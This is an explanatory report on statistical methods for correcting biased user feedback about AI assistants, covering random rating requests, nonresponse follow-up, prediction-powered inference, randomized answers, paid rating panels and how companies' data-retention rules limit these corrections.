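### Asking users at random

If the assistant asks for a rating in 2% of the 10,000 conversations and 40% of those users answer, the company gets 80 ratings. If the people who answer are typical of those asked, the standard error is √(0.68 × 0.32 / 80), or about 5 points. In pattern 2, the estimate from the 244 volunteers was off by 32 points.

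The users who answer may not be typical. Suppose the company asks 136 satisfied users and 64 dissatisfied users, and 48 of the satisfied users and 32 of the dissatisfied users answer. Dissatisfied users are then 1.4 times as likely to answer, and satisfaction among those who answer is 60%, eight points below the 68% among all 200. If dissatisfied users were three times as likely to answer, as they are with the thumbs in pattern 2, the ratings would show 41% satisfaction. A request might bring κ closer to 1, because it reaches people who would never have looked for a button, but the company can be sure only that the worst-case range narrows from 98 points to 60.

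The company can also use the answers to estimate how biased its ordinary thumbs ratings are. If the answers are typical, about 48 of the 80 would concern coding, where 80% of users are satisfied. Comparing those 48 answers with the 48 approvals and 36 disapprovals from volunteers would typically put κ for coding between 2.2 and 4.5. The company could then use this range, drawn from its own users, in its sensitivity analysis.

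Anthropic runs a survey of this kind in Claude Code, its coding agent. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, a prompt asks "How is Claude doing this session?", and a setting controls the probability that it appears. The response records only the rating, and Anthropic cannot train on it. A second question asks whether Anthropic may look at the transcript. The survey can therefore track satisfaction, but Anthropic can learn which answers people disliked only from users who also agree to share their transcripts, and those users may differ from the rest.

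Requests for feedback can annoy people. One user's blog post, *Disable "How is Claude doing this session" feedback prompts in Claude Code*, complains that the survey appears in the middle of work and explains how to switch it off. Anyone who switches it off has no chance of being asked again, and such people may be less satisfied than average. But the burden can be small if requests are rare. At a rate of 2%, someone with four conversations a month would see about one request a year. A programmer with 60 would see about 14, so the company might limit how often it asks each person and record the lower probability of being asked. Because the company chooses whom to ask at random, it can also measure the harm requests do by comparing later product use between people who were asked and people who weren't.

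### Following up people who do not answer

Houseman, in *Statistical Treatment of the Nonresponse Problem*, gives a simple formula for the bias that remains:

bias = share who do not answer × (average among those who answer − average among those who do not).

In pattern 2 this is 97.6% × (36% − 69%), or −32 points, and in the example with 200 requests it is 60% × (60% − 73%), or −8 points. Reweighting is an attempt to estimate the gap in brackets, while persistence reduces the share it is multiplied by. Houseman reports a 1950 American survey about citrus fruit in which interviewers got answers from 46% of households on the first visit and 87% after repeated visits. He also warned of "too much confidence that weighting poor data will give good results."

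Pursuing everyone is expensive. In 1946, Hansen and Hurwitz, in *The Problem of Nonresponse in Sample Surveys*, proposed pursuing only a random part of the people who had not answered. If a company asks n users, of whom n₁ answer and n₂ do not, the estimate is

(n₁ / n) × average among those who answered + (n₂ / n) × average among those followed up.

In the example, 80 users answered, 48 of them satisfied, and 120 did not. Suppose the company picks 60 of the 120 at random, offers them a small payment, and gets an answer from all of them. About 44 should be satisfied. The estimate is then

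0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 73.3% = 68%,

which is the true figure. Each follow-up answer counts twice because it also stands for someone whom the company did not pursue. The variance, as given in *Subsampling rules for item non response of an estimator*, is

σ² / n + W₂ × (K − 1) × σ₂² / n.

Here σ² is the variance of opinion among all users, σ₂² is the variance among those who did not answer at first, W₂ is their share, and the company follows up one in K of them. In this example K is 2 and the standard error is 4.1 points. Following up all 120 would double the cost and reduce the standard error only to 3.3 points.

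Houseman notes that the method works best when the first request is cheap and gets many answers, and the follow-up costs far more. It would therefore suit randomly issued feedback requests better than thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, because if a company followed up with users who had not pressed either button, the original ratings would make up only 2.4% of the estimate.

Government surveys use the method on a large scale. NORC, a survey research organisation, describes how the US Census Bureau posts questionnaires for its American Community Survey, telephones households that don't reply, and then selects a subsample of those it still hasn't reached. A chat company would find it harder to persuade people to respond. If only 36 of the 60 users answered the follow-up, those who didn't would still represent 24% of everyone asked. A ten-point difference between them and the rest would cause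 an error of 2.4 points.

### Combining a few random ratings with many predictions

Eighty ratings are too few for most comparisons. If a plain answer satisfies 55% of users and a warm one satisfies 45%, the company would need about 390 random ratings of each to detect the difference. At the same request and response rates, collecting them would take nearly 100,000 advice conversations. Prediction-powered inference can reduce the number of ratings needed by combining a small random sample with predicted ratings for every conversation.

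The predictions can come from the biased ratings. A model trained on the thumbs in pattern 2 would learn that 57% of coding users and 25% of advice users are satisfied. The company then takes three steps:

1. It averages the predictions over all 10,000 conversations, which gives 44%.
2. It compares predictions with real opinions in the random sample. If 68% of those users are satisfied and the average prediction for them is 44%, the predictions are 24 points too low.
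3. It adds the 24 points to the 44%, which gives 68%.

This is the doubly robust estimator from earlier, with a response probability that the company set itself. Survey statisticians published the same formula in 1976, as Mozer notes in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026). According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), the newer work on prediction-powered inference extends the formula from averages to other quantities, such as regression coefficients.

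The predictions reduce chance error but do not correct bias. If satisfaction in the random sample were 60% because annoyed users were more likely to answer, the combined estimate would also be 60%. The gain in precision depends on how closely the predictions match individual users' opinions. These predictions are based only on the topic, so they reduce the standard error only slightly, from 5.2 points to 5.0.

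Poor predictions can even increase it. The general formula, as set out in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), therefore multiplies every prediction by a number λ:

λ × average prediction over all conversations + average of (Y − λ × prediction) over the random sample.

The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the predictions are biased. The company ignores the predictions at λ = 0 and uses them fully at λ = 1. If a language model correctly identifies 90% of satisfied users and 60% of dissatisfied ones, the best λ is 0.57, and the standard error falls to 4.4 points, as if 112 users had answered instead of 80.

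Real graders may be worse. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) compared a language model's choices with about 55,000 human choices from Chatbot Arena and found that the two agreed 68% of the time. If the errors were equally common in both directions and each answer won half the time, using those predictions with λ = 1 would make an estimated win rate less precise than using human choices alone. With the best λ, the predictions would improve precision as much as collecting about 16% more human choices. Models have also been poor at detecting silent dissatisfaction, so a company should expect a modest saving until it has measured its own grader.

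Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, applied the same correction to training. They had cheap labels for a large set of answer pairs and correct labels for a fifth of them. Their corrected loss is

average loss with cheap labels − average of (loss with cheap label − loss with correct label),

where the second average covers only the pairs with both labels. They used it in a method that trains the assistant directly on choices, without a separate reward model. The table shows how often another language model preferred the trained assistant's answer to a reference answer.

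| Task and source of the cheap labels | Mixed labels, no correction | Corrected | All labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 40% of labels flipped at random | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Chat, 40% of labels flipped at random | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Chat, labels from a weak language model | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The last row is the most relevant because a weak model's mistakes are more systematic than random flips. But in that test a stronger language model, not people, supplied the "correct" labels. The researchers also did not report a version trained on the correct fifth alone, so the results do not show how much the weak model's labels added.

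A company could produce the cheap labels by training a reward model on volunteers' choices and using it to label every pair in the random sample. It could not use the choices themselves as the labels, because each pair needs one and most users in the sample never volunteered a choice.

### Randomising which answers users see

Random requests still cover only the answers that the earlier model writes, so satisfaction with the new model that asks 30% of advice users a question could be anywhere from 37.5% to 67.5%. Suppose the company had made the old model ask a question in a random 1% of its 4,000 advice conversations and had requested a rating each time. At a 40% response rate, it would have 16 ratings. An estimate of satisfaction with the questions based on those ratings would typically be off by 12 points, but the overall estimate would be off by only about four, because only 30% of the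 new model's replies are questions.

A trial can be justified even though it gives some users an answer that is probably worse, because it can prevent more dissatisfaction than it causes. If the questions satisfied 40% of users instead of 50%, the trial would leave four more people dissatisfied, whereas releasing the new model without a trial would leave 120 more dissatisfied among the next 4,000. This reasoning applies to differences in style or helpfulness, but it does not justify giving people medical advice that the company believes is dangerous. A company should therefore randomise only among answers it would be willing to give anyone.

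When the company shows an answer, it should also record the probability of showing it. Sites like Chatbot Arena show some pairs of models more often than others. They may favour new models, models with similar scores, or good models that keep visitors happy. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this with inverse probability weighting, using the recorded chance of showing each pair. Without the weights, the ranking can depend on which pairs the site shows most often, however many people vote. This happens when one score per model cannot capture people's preferences, for example if A usually beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

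Sargent and colleagues also add a language model's predictions and choose a separate λ for each pair. In their simulations, their method cut the cost of evaluation by up to 53% without losing precision, partly because the site could show expensive models less often. But they prove that the site can stop showing pairs at random only if the predictions are perfect.

Drawing several answers from the same model may not provide enough variety. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested how often a set of four answers to an everyday question included one that reflected traditional values, such as religious belief. The average across models was 15% with ordinary random draws, and 60% when they asked a model to write four answers "that represent diverse values". Fine-tuning on the ordinary draws barely moved models towards the values the researchers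 chose, but models trained on the varied sets beat the originals about 70% to 90% of the time. A language model made the choices in these training experiments, so they show what models can learn from varied answers, not what people prefer. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar similarly call for collecting the combinations that existing data lack.

### Paying a panel

A company can also recruit people who would never have used the product or pressed a feedback button. The best-documented example is PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They paid 1,500 people born in 75 countries £9 an hour for an average of 70 minutes, or about £16,000 in total. Participants filled in a survey about themselves, wrote their own prompts, and rated answers from up to four models chosen at random from a set of 21. The British and American samples were matched to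 census figures for age, gender and ethnicity.

Groups differed in what they asked and what they liked. Older people talked more about elections and travel than younger people did. One model, Mistral 7B, ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans. Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting different groups of 100 people pick one model for everyone. Groups of men tended to pick worse models for the American population as a whole than representative groups did. Groups of white people tended to pick better ones, but these left non-white people worse off. The most popular model had a 45% chance of being an American participant's favourite when shown with three others.

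For Community Alignment, a later and much larger panel, Zhang and colleagues collected 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, paying them between $28 and $90 an hour. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how much people disagree about the same answers. Ordinary use almost never provides this, because each user sees a different conversation. In a separate survey of 15,000 people in the same countries, Zhang and colleagues found wide differences in values within every country. The English answers of 21 models matched the preferences of only 41% of people.

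The main objection to panels is that paid raters judge questions they have no stake in. Both panels partly address this by letting people write their own prompts, but someone who invents a legal question does not have to live with the advice. PRISM also steered two thirds of its conversations towards personal values or controversies and limited answers to about 50 words. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than on Chatbot Arena. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the topics, the people or their incentives could explain the gap, so a company can't tell from it which ranking is closer to its own users' views.

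Payment can also affect what people say, so even complete responses can be misleading. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) paid online workers to chat with a randomly assigned model, then interviewed them automatically. The average rating across 1,206 sessions was 4.6 out of 5. But the workers' written opinions of the assistant in general averaged 2.0 out of 3, meaning mediocre, when scored by another model. Workers needed a 99% approval record from previous jobs to qualify, so some may have worried that a low rating would look uncooperative.

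But detachment may also have an advantage, because people may care less about being flattered over a question that someone else wrote. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found almost no preference for answers that agreed with the user in the English data from Community Alignment, where the chosen answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 16.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 15.7%. The analysis does not test whether detachment is the reason.

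A panel is therefore most useful for learning about missing groups and about disagreement over the same answer. Random requests are better for learning how well the product serves its users.

### What companies may keep

Privacy rules may prevent a company from keeping the unrated conversations that inverse probability weighting needs. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, people who have opted out of training can still rate a response thumbs up or down, and OpenAI may then train on the entire conversation. Their other conversations remain excluded, so the training data can include conversations these users rated but none they left unrated.

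Anthropic's rules for business customers create a different gap in the data. According to its *Is my data used for model training?*, when someone rates a response with a thumbs up or down, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years. Before using the feedback, it removes the link to the user's identity, and it does not combine the feedback with the person's other conversations. This protects users, but it prevents Anthropic from using their past rating habits to estimate how likely each person is to give feedback, or from weighting people equally rather than conversations. Anthropic normally keeps business users' Claude Code sessions for 30 days, so it deletes unrated sessions long before rated ones. An organisation's administrators can also turn off the thumbs, which removes all its members from the feedback.

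Companies can make some corrections without keeping personal records. To weight ratings by topic, they need only the number of conversations on each topic, which they can count before deleting the text. They could also calculate a rating's weight when the user submits it and store only the weight, although they could not later recalculate it with a better model. Ratings requested at random need even less data, because every conversation has the same chance of a request. To adjust for people who ignore the request, companies can count how many people they asked and how many answered on each topic.
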